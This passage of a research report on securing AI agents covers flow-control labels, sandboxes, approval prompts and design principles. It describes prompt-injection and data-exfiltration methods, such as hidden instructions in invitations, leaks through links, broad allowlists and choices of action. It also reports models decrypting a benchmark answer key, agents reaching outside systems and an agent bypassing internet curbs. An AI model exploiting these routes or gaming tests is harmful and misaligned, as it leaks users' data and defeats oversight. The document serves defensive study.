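CaMeL appears to reduce usefulness less. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites its published result on AgentDojo, in which the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL's guarantees and 84% without a defence. The figures for the different designs come from separate experiments, so they don't show which design is better.

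### Prudentia and the endorsement of data

Telling the planner about the rules is a simple change that could prevent the avoidable failures. FIDES gives its planner no information about the policies it enforces, so the planner may taint its context just before it needs a protected tool. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to correct this. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the software keeps the planner informed of its context's label. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

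Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data. If the user confirms that a hidden text is trustworthy, Prudentia relabels it as trusted and shows it to the planner without tainting the context. The alternative is to open the text without asking, which taints the context, and then request approval for each protected call.

Endorsement saves nine questions on the ten-item to-do list described earlier, but it adds an unnecessary one when no protected call follows. In a run that Kolluri and colleagues reproduce, the user wanted summaries of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The planner determined that it would not need a protected tool after reading the texts, so it opened them without endorsement and finished without asking any questions.

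In each of the ten approvals, the user judges a specific action, such as sending the salary list to a particular address, and may notice that the address looks wrong. For the single endorsement, the user has to judge a whole text before anyone knows how the agent will act on it. When only one protected call will follow, approving the call takes no more questions than endorsing the text and gives the user more information to judge by. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work but suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, which in Task B could draw the worker's attention to the items that outsiders wrote.

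Prudentia has no declassification, the equivalent procedure for confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to share a private fact depends on the situation, so a person should approve each disclosure separately.

Here is how the designs would handle the two tasks:

| Design | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner with checks | The summary needs approval | Every protected action needs approval |
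| Hidden variables only | The planner can forward the invitations but not summarise them | The planner cannot choose an action |
| With an isolated model | The summary goes out without approval | The planner still cannot choose an action |
| With limited answers | No change | Known types of action can run; a payment needs approval if the account must be trusted |
| With endorsement | No change | One question covers the whole list |

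### Completion and approvals with Prudentia

Kolluri and colleagues used AgentDojo and four models to compare Prudentia with FIDES and with a cautious agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. The table uses their full results. "Without approvals" means TCR@0, and "load" means approval load.

| Model | Cautious, without approvals | FIDES, without approvals | Prudentia, without approvals | Cautious, load | FIDES, load | Prudentia, load |
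|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. On GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without any, though FIDES needed fewer partly because it finished only 56.3% of tasks, even with unlimited approvals. On GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES, and its completion rate without approvals was 15.6 percentage points higher. GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that was not trained to reason before answering, and Kolluri and colleagues say that reasoning models handle variables and labels better.

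The GPT-5 result is the best evidence that flow control need not prevent much useful work. Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks without any approvals, while the cautious agent completed 72.3% with no limit on approvals. Prudentia had little room to improve without approvals, because Costa and colleagues count 77 of the 97 tasks (79%) as data-independent.

Prudentia uses more computation than a basic agent with policy checks. With GPT-4o, it cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the setting, or roughly four to ten times as much as the basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost. A few cents matter little if the task would otherwise interrupt an office worker, but they could add up for a service that runs millions of tasks.

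### The WASP result

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser. WASP uses copies of GitLab and the discussion site Reddit, with hostile text in posts and issues. Prudentia replaced all user-written text with variables but left the buttons and text boxes visible. It allowed clicks and typing only in a trusted context.

Across four models, hostile text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every comparison. The largest gain was on Reddit with o3-mini, where completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3% because injected instructions could no longer distract the planner.

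These results look perfect partly because the tasks were so easy. WASP's 84 test cases combine many attacks with only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and voting for a post, and an agent can do both without reading anything another user wrote. WASP therefore confirms that hiding text works well for tasks like Task A, but provides no evidence about Task B.

### Later tests

The newest model in either Microsoft study is GPT-5, which is more than a year old. Its age limits the findings on usefulness more than those on security, because ordinary code enforces the policies whatever the model proposes. If the trend from GPT-4o to GPT-5 has continued, the added controls should reduce task completion less for newer models, but that is an extrapolation from four models.

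Later work by other researchers has mostly tested how well these restrictions protect against attacks. *A2M* (2026) applied checks modelled on FIDES to an agent built on GLM-4.6 and found that they greatly reduced harm, but three kinds of attack still succeeded in roughly 11% to 23% of attempts. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that corrupt the data an agent relies on. Hiding untrusted data in variables cut the attacks' success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. Only the strictest form of tracking, combined with precise policies, brought it to zero, and the researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to define in real use.

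Neither result contradicts the zero that Costa and colleagues reported, since the attacks, policies and software differed. But the two results show that a company can't assume the same protection just because its software tracks labels. It has to check which data the labels cover and which actions the policies restrict.

### What labels cannot guarantee

A flow control depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its addresses, although someone may have shared the message more widely. The experimental version of FIDES that Microsoft released in May 2026 treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the calendar tool were unlabelled, the outsider's invitation would enter the planner's context as trusted text. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more work until developers had labelled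 every tool.

Correct labels can also be too coarse. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to its tool server, which marks everything from a private repository as trusted, but an employee with a grudge could put an injection in that repository. FIDES likewise treats tool descriptions as trusted, while *PACE* (2026) considers deployments where attackers can write the descriptions that the planner reads.

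Information can also leak through the agent's choice of actions. FIDES formally guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect of the agent's calls, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data with the same public parts. Explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) to have the same public parts as well. The definition compares the effects of one fixed series of calls, so it does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of that series.

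For example, suppose the policies treat opening an internal web page as harmless. An agent reads a salary, then opens one page if the salary is above £60,000 and another if it is not. Whoever runs the website can then tell whether the salary is above £60,000, although no message contained it. With 1,024 pages to choose from, a single visit could reveal any salary up to about £102,000 to the nearest £100. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agent programs, argues that such leaks can be made efficient and that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions after the agent has read anything secret.

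A text's influence can also spread through the assistant's memory. Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that influence spreads when a model rewords a text, bases a decision on it or saves it for a later session. If the assistant stores a note about the outsider's invitation without its label, it may treat the note as trusted next week. Their system, NeuroTaint, traced such influence substantially better than FIDES on their own 400-scenario benchmark. But it audits records of what the agent did after the run, so it can't stop an action. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which works during the run. It lists every record that a reply might derive from and gives the full records to a checker, so that the checker can recognise a paraphrase.

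Labels also don't protect against the agent's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues say that flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a safeguard against a model that misunderstands its task. Suppose the payroll clerk asks the assistant to email July's salaries to Sam, and it picks a customer called Sam instead of the auditor. No untrusted text was involved, so the call satisfies trusted action. Email needs to satisfy only one policy, so the message goes out. Requiring permitted flow as well would stop it, but would also stop the clerk from sending the salaries to the auditor unless the auditor was already permitted to read them.

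## Sandboxes, network limits and approval prompts

Scopes, labels and policies require somebody to describe the task or the data in advance, but a sandbox does not. It applies the same limits on files, processes and network addresses whether a program is doing what the user asked, obeying an attacker or making a mistake. Coding agents are the main users of sandboxes because they write and run their own programs, which makes their actions hard to list beforehand.

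### How a sandbox works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works mostly through Bash, a program that carries out typed commands. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the limits that apply to those commands once a programmer turns the sandbox on:

- **Files:** A command can read most of the computer, but it can write only to the project's folder and a few other permitted places.
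- **Processes:** Any program that a command starts has the same limits, and so does any program started by that one.
- **Network:** A command cannot connect to the internet directly. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses.

Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug:

1. The agent runs the project's tests, which save their results in the project folder. The sandbox allows this.
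2. The tests need a missing library, so the agent runs a command to download it. The proxy finds that the download site is not on its list, and Claude Code asks the programmer.
3. The programmer approves the site. The proxy adds it to the list and forwards the request.
4. The library's installation script tries to change a settings file in the programmer's home folder. The operating system refuses, and the script gets an error.

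A check on the command's text would probably have missed the fourth step, as it missed the hidden violations in Zheng and colleagues' test.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. A manipulated agent with open network access could send the programmer's secret keys to an attacker, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to get around the network limit.

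Some of Claude Code's defaults favor convenience. Commands can read the files that hold the user's cloud service passwords unless somebody blocks the folders containing them. If the sandbox cannot start because software is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands outside the sandbox. An administrator can change both settings.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares this sandbox with two stronger kinds of isolation:

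| Product | Isolation | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | The user has to understand commands well enough to approve exceptions |
| Claude.ai, when it runs code | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The code cannot reach the user's own files, and the workspace disappears after the session |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | Virtual machine (a simulated computer) on the user's computer | A whole virtual machine has to start, and the company's security software cannot inspect it |

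Cowork's users are less likely to understand commands, so Anthropic gave them a fixed boundary that relies less on their judgment. The first version ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so that the agent could still reply and help find the fault.

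### What a sandbox can and cannot judge

A sandbox can restrict an agent's actions by file path, process or network destination, but it has no record of the reason for an action. OpenAI (2026) describes the same gap in ordinary security logs, which show that a process started or a file changed but not why. OpenAI's security team therefore reads them alongside logs from its coding agent, Codex. The Codex logs can include the user's request and each approval.

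A sandbox can be more reliable because it ignores the reason for an action. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine. One step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a filter that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic work in such a case, because they apply whatever the user appears to want.

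In Task A, a sandbox can stop a script that contacts the outsider's server, but not an email sent through the permitted mail service. The email may not pass through the sandbox's network at all. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that in the cloud version of Claude Code, calls to connectors, which link the agent to other services, go through Anthropic's servers and bypass the session's list of approved addresses. GitHub likewise exempts MCP servers from the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent. If the worker's calendar and mail were connectors, an administrator could block all network access from the sandbox, and both Task A and the theft by email would still work. Preventing the theft would require a rule limiting who can receive the agent's emails.

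Approving an address can also allow more than the administrator intended. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that a malicious document in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and it now recommends treating each approved address as a grant of every function available there.

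### What a closed network costs

Closing the network removes three functions that programmers often need:

- **Installing packages:** Most software depends on libraries that other people publish online. If one is missing, the agent may be unable to run the program or its tests.
- **Reading current documentation:** A library may have changed since the model's training, and without the new documentation the agent may call functions that no longer exist.
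- **Web research:** The agent cannot look up an unfamiliar error message, compare products or check a recent fact.

Designers can restore some of the usefulness lost to network limits without giving the agent open internet access. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex gives setup scripts full internet access, then turns it off by default before the agent starts. This works if the programmer can list the necessary packages beforehand, but not if the agent finds it needs another one partway through the task. For research, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a search tool that returns results from a stored index instead of opening live pages. This exposes the agent to fewer hostile pages but may miss recent ones, and OpenAI still advises users not to trust the results.

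Some tools fail in a sandbox even when the network is available. Docker, a common tool for packaging and running software, does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a programmer who needs it has to let it run outside.

Makers of coding agents have chosen different defaults for network access. Zed, a code editor, forbids network requests, while Mistral, a French AI company, gives its agent outbound access so it can install packages, read documentation and use other services.

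| Agent | Default network access |
|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | None for commands; web search uses stored results |
| Codex in the cloud | Full during setup, then none |
| Zed | None |
| Claude Code's local sandbox | No addresses approved in advance; Claude Code asks about each new one |
| Claude Code in the cloud | A list of package sites, GitHub and other development services |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own services and a list of sites for downloading packages |
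| Mistral's coding agent | Outbound access managed by Mistral |

A list of permitted addresses, or allowlist, is a reasonable compromise for programming because many projects download packages from the same few dozen sites. It is less useful for research, where nobody knows beforehand which page has the answer.

A convenient allowlist may be too broad. OpenAI offers an optional list of about 70 domains for common packages, including all of GitHub, where anyone can open an account. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub can let data leak out. Anthropic's proxy also checks only the requested site's name and doesn't read the encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its destination.

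Administrators can narrow network access further. OpenAI lets them allow only requests that retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a program can still leak a salary figure by putting it in the address of a page it requests. GitHub lets them approve one section of a website instead of the whole site. In Claude Code's cloud version, a separate proxy holds the user's real GitHub credentials and lets the agent upload changes only to the branch it is working on.

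Open network access restores every function, but Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read. The risk therefore depends on what the agent can read. An agent that works on public code and has no access to passwords or private files has little to leak, but it would need much tighter network limits if it could also read a salary database.

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub justify their defaults by the risk of leaks and hostile instructions, but their guides do not compare the agents' success with the network on and off. In the absence of such figures, an employer can make a rough estimate from its own work. Here is an invented case with 100 programming tasks, in which each task succeeds if the agent has the access it needs:

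| What the task needs | Tasks | No network | Allowlist | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the project's files | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Packages from common sites | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Pages nobody can predict | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total completed | 100 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

In this case the allowlist recovers three quarters of the lost tasks. A company that mostly does market research would have very different numbers.

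A proper experiment would have to prevent cheating. With an open network, an agent might find published solutions to the test tasks, and its higher score would then overstate how much access helps with real work. Anthropic reports that its models have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and have recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

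Asking a person before each risky action avoids many of these losses. The agent can use any site or tool the user approves, and the user knows what the task is for, which is information a sandbox lacks. Claude Code originally worked this way. It could read files freely, but it asked before changing a file, running most commands or using the network.

Approval prompts take up programmers' time and attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* observes that a programmer cannot start a large task and walk away, because the agent will soon stop and wait for an answer. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, says the problem is worse for programmers who run several agents at once, because they have to switch between the agents' prompts.

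After enough prompts, people stop reading them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and its August figure, mentioned earlier, was 97%. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. People evidently do object when asked about the task as a whole, though they review a plan, like a whole to-do list, before the agent has acted on the details.

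Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence of fatigue. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Users also find ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. Prompting for every action may give less protection than prompting less often, because users turn the prompts off.

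### How a firm limit can make an agent more useful

A sandbox removes the reason for many prompts. If a command can change only the project folder and contact only approved sites, the user doesn't have to check whether it will damage the rest of the computer. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor says that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that when they do stop, it is mostly to request internet access.

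Suppose a job takes an agent an hour of work and needs 50 approvals, each of which takes the user a minute to notice and answer. The job takes 110 minutes. With 84% fewer prompts, it needs eight approvals and takes 68 minutes. The agent may also get much further while the user is at lunch, because it has fewer prompts to stop at.

Users might also judge approval prompts more accurately if they saw fewer of them. In a session with 100 prompts, the last 50 would come at the stage when Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. After an 84% reduction, all 16 remaining prompts would come early, when the testers caught about 17%. That is still a poor rate, so the sandbox would have to provide the main protection.

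This makes a sandbox more useful than a system that constantly asks for approval, even though the sandbox forbids more, as long as most of the work fits inside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. In Task B, an agent could tidy a folder of files inside a sandbox without asking for approval, but booking a room or paying an invoice would take it outside the sandbox, where it would have to ask again.

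Removing approval prompts inside the sandbox also removes the user's chance to catch mistakes there. An agent can delete a week's work without leaving the project folder. Cowork offers a folder setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. OpenAI prevents the agent from changing the project folder's version history, and recommends saving versions often so the user can restore one. These measures suit a sandbox well because they limit the damage without interrupting the user.

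### What the published figures leave out

The 84% figure comes from Anthropic staff using the company's own product, and Anthropic published it in the post that announced the sandbox. The company did not report there how many sessions or prompts the figure covers, or how it chose them. Anthropic's programmers may do different work from its customers and may have configured the sandbox better. Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026 without mentioning that it came from internal use.

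The number also measures interruptions, not completed work. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may ask to run it outside the sandbox, which adds a prompt. But the agent may instead give up on the command, or an administrator may have forbidden such requests. In either case the prompt count falls even though the task may fail. Like approval load, the figure is useful only alongside a completion rate, which the post does not give.

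Cursor and Anthropic have different products and users, and they may count interruptions differently, which could explain the gap between Cursor's 40% and Anthropic's 84%. Both results show that a sandbox reduces interruptions, but they don't establish how large the reduction would be at another company.

The test with paid testers has a different weakness. The testers worked on code that was not their own, so they had less reason to protect it than a programmer has at work.

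Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's May account as an exception. Anthropic has also published its sandbox's code, which lets outsiders check how the limits work but not whether the usage figures are accurate.

### Letting a model answer the prompts

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a second model that answers approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would otherwise need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or contacting a blocked site. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. If the reviewing model fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

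Anthropic's version, auto mode, has more published results. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed; at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16. Adding a tired human reviewer to auto mode would have helped very little in this test.

The cost is an occasional false denial. Anthropic gives the rate as roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a session with 200 harmless commands is:

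1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A blocked action need not end the task, because the agent can look for another way or ask the user. Anthropic reports that programmers who use auto mode at its business customers complete about 25% more sets of code changes. Some of that difference may reflect who chooses auto mode, since people who already rely heavily on agents have the most to gain from it.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too, although its published results cover only Claude Code. Those results may not apply to office work, because handling emails and calendar entries raises different questions from running a programmer's commands. Auto mode also still relies on a model's judgement, and Anthropic describes it as one layer to use inside a sandbox.

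### When a company stops tool use altogether

Sandboxes can also fail, as in the OpenAI incident described earlier. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had reached outside organisations' systems during testing.

After a further incident that September, OpenAI imposed the most extreme restriction in this field by taking the tools away. It paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company had already stopped the training run that produced the incident.

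On a plain reading, the pause stopped OpenAI's researchers from training or testing these models with tools and from using them as agents. Without tools, a model can still answer questions, but it cannot run programs, search the web or change files. It was unclear from the announcement whether training without tools also stopped, and the press generally reported a pause in the training of OpenAI's latest models.

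The pause protects against misuse of tools as completely as a system that refuses every request, but it also prevents a similar amount of useful work. It may also last longer because researchers would normally test a new safeguard by running the models with tools. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

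## Principles proposed for balancing security and usefulness

Few companies can remove all of their agents' tools, as OpenAI did, so most need a principle for deciding which powers an agent may keep. The oldest principles still in use date from 1975, and people who build or attack agents have proposed several more since 2025.

### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight design principles, including least privilege and complete mediation. Three of the others directly concern usefulness.

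The first principle is safe defaults, which means a system should refuse any access that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because it makes mistakes easier to discover. If an administrator forgets to permit the manager's address in Task A, the worker gets no summary and complains. Nobody complains if the administrator forgets to forbid outside addresses, so the gap stays open until an attacker uses it. This reasoning holds only if whoever is refused access reports it. An agent may try a broader tool instead, as many did in Yang and colleagues' tests, so the administrator needs a record of refused calls.

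The second principle is simplicity, which the paper calls economy of mechanism. A flaw that allows unwanted access does not show up in normal use, so someone has to find it by inspecting the mechanism. This is practical only if the mechanism is small.

The third principle is psychological acceptability. Protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly, and it should match their idea of what they are protecting. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds that people tend to reject or disable burdensome controls.

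Zhang and colleagues built these ideas into a design called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. One component gives the temporary agent only the personal data it needs, and a firewall with fixed rules checks its messages to outside services. After each task, the software adjusts its data-sharing policy using a score that combines task success with privacy, so users don't have to write policies themselves. The researchers report that AgentSandbox had high utility in tests, with and without attacks, and much lower privacy risk.

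This design makes protection easier to use but is more complex. It has five main components, and its data-sharing policy consists of prompts that change over time, which are harder to inspect than a short list of rules. The fixed firewall is meant to catch errors in the part that learns.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a rule that needs no new software. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of these:

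- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data

If an agent can read private data, process untrusted content and send data externally, an attacker can use a prompt injection to make it fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of these abilities leaves the attacker with nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data.

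Willison does not trust filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, so he advises people who mix tools from different suppliers to avoid any setup that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

He supports this with a list of 14 earlier attacks on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others between April 2023 and February 2025. The companies fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route the data left by. This is some evidence that removing one power works, though nobody has measured how many tasks users lose by following the rule.

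The third power is hard to remove because a tool can leak data by loading an image or by offering a link for someone to click. In Task A, an administrator could restrict the mail tool to the manager's address, but the hostile invitation might still get the agent to put details of the other meetings in the address of a link in the summary. If the manager clicked the link, the attacker would receive those details. To prevent this, the mail software would also have to remove links.

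### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, develops the same idea for developers. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

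If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, it should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer supplies another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a hostile message. The developer can remove any one of the three properties, and in Task A the choice makes a large difference:

| What the developer removes | How | Effect on Task A |
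|---|---|---|
| A | Process only messages from trusted senders | The summary leaves out the outsider's meeting |
| B | Give the agent no private data | The agent has no calendar to summarise |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The manager gets the full summary |

An agent's properties can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with open internet access and loses its ability to communicate when it switches to internal systems. The switch must be one-way because hostile text from the internet may still be in the agent's context.

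In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because property C covers harmful changes as well as theft. He also described *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 500 human attackers in a competition defeated all 12. These results support the premise behind both rules, that developers should not rely on detecting hostile text, but they do not test the rules themselves.

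Meta gives only hypothetical examples and no figures for usefulness. The closest measurement comes from Costa and colleagues, who found that adding policy checks to a basic planner halved the number of office tasks it completed. However, nobody in their test could approve a blocked call, which Meta's rule would allow.

### Least agency and least autonomy

The non-profit OWASP (2025), known for its lists of software security risks, introduced "least agency" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The security vendor ThreatLocker emphasises avoiding autonomy where it adds no value.

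These readings could lead to different systems. Under the first reading, Task A might still use an agent, with fewer decisions left to the model. Under the second, it might not need an agent. Ordinary code could fetch the calendar, ask a model without tools to summarize it, and email the summary to the manager. The worker would lose nothing in Task A, but the same code could not do Task B.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-leader of the OWASP list, gives an example of why least privilege may not be enough. A tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and emails a summary of the deleted data to an outsider. The agent is permitted to use the tools involved in each step. Under least agency, fixed code could determine which records are old, and the model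 would write only the summary.

OWASP presents least agency as one of several defences. According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, its advice on misused tools also includes least privilege, approval of individual actions and sandboxes that limit outgoing traffic. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) link most of the listed risks to real incidents. This is evidence that the risks exist, but not that reducing autonomy prevents them.

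"Least autonomy" sounds similar but addresses a different problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) examines what an agent could bring about through other agents it can influence. For example, a calendar agent that cannot open salary records can ask a mail agent to send them.

Parisel measures how far apart two actions are in the company's structure:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. *F* rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources. If the calendar and the salary database belong to different departments and the salaries have the highest sensitivity, *d* = 2 × 0.5 = 1. If two resources in the same department have that same sensitivity, *d* = 2 × 0.125 = 0.25.

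The company then sets a threshold. Two agents are linked if the greatest distance between their relevant actions reaches the threshold and either they can exchange messages or one can write something the other reads. Each agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach through these links. With a threshold of 0.5, Parisel's method would flag the calendar agent's link to the mail agent.

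A flagged link justifies adding a check but doesn't prove that data has flowed. Parisel offers only a formal theory with an illustrative example, so nobody knows how many real attacks it would reveal or how many harmless arrangements it would flag. It might flag nearly everything in a company where one central agent can message all the others.

### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, published its own proposal in August 2026. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, contrasts it with attempts to make each access decision smarter. His approach is to make the agent's capability smaller, so that there is less to judge. The central rule is to "authorize every action against the task and its accumulated state". It works like this:

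1. An administrator writes a template for a type of task, naming the data, actions and recipients it needs.
2. When a task starts, software keeps only those permissions that the template, the user's authority and the company's policies all allow. This sets a ceiling for the whole task, and the agent's credential expires when the task ends.
3. The software checks every call against the ceiling and refuses anything the template does not include.
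4. If the agent requests protected data, the software holds the data back and first removes the powers named in the policy, such as outside connections. It releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

Silverlock calls the fourth step the Trust Ratchet because permissions can only shrink during a task. In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. It is also allowed to open a support case with the processor. One ledger entry contains hostile instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The attack fails because the software removed the support tool before it released the processor's report. The agent can still send its finance team a status and some totals, but no free text.

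Task A fits this model fairly well. The template would include this week's calendar and the manager's address and leave out the salary database. But a meeting summary has to be free text, so the hostile invitation could still distort it. For Task B, the administrator would need a template broad enough for any likely item, and reading the list might then remove a tool needed for one of the items.

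The ratchet resembles the labels in FIDES, but it applies one state to the whole task instead of labelling each piece of data. This makes it easier for operators to inspect and test, but Silverlock acknowledges that it will block more legitimate work if the policy is broad. He doesn't claim to solve the problem of an assistant shared by people with different permissions. The proposal gives reasons for its design but reports no experiment.

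### Controls graded by consequence

Another approach matches the control to the harm an action could do, to save people's attention for decisions that matter. An agent can make low-risk reads without asking, while payments and deletions need a person's approval. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, for instance, asks before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

Iyer and Babu's risk scores for tools are one version of grading, and their tests are direct evidence for it. They justify hiding risky tools by arguing that every visible tool is a standing grant of authority.

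The system should still check whether a user has the right to make a tool call, even when the call doesn't need the user's approval. A scale that grades calls only by what they change would rate a salary lookup as harmless, even if a junior employee has no right to make it. The grade should also depend on the call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. If every email needs approval, a worker will have to approve each weekly summary, and the approval will become routine.

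### What is binding and what is advice

Most of these proposals are not binding, and neither is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research document separate from the Singapore government's framework for agentic AI. It recommends limiting an agent's access to what its current task needs, adjusting that limit as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorization for any increase. It also recommends that developers check tool access before each action and limit the rate of calls, that organisations using agents require fresh authorization for actions outside the task, and that cloud companies provide isolated environments.

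NIST's August warning about agents that use people's existing accounts was also advice, as were the remarks on agent privileges that MeriTalk reported from the Washington conference. A security company's technology chief there also wanted the staff responsible for an agent to have a "kill switch". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits.

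The law can make similar advice mandatory. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, as hard limits on which data an agent may access and which decisions it must leave to a person. The GDPR, for example, requires organisations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. An employer subject to the GDPR would struggle to justify letting an assistant read salary records to summarise meetings.

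Financial companies may also have to prove that they followed the principle. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that helped a financial company check its customers' identities. The agent's tools used accounts with broad permissions because the company's system could not limit a credential to one case. The agent had not misused any tool, but its unnecessary access was still an audit finding. The paper argues that an organisation breaches its duties by giving an agent such access, even before any attack. Whether this applies to a particular organisation depends on which laws cover it and when their duties take effect.

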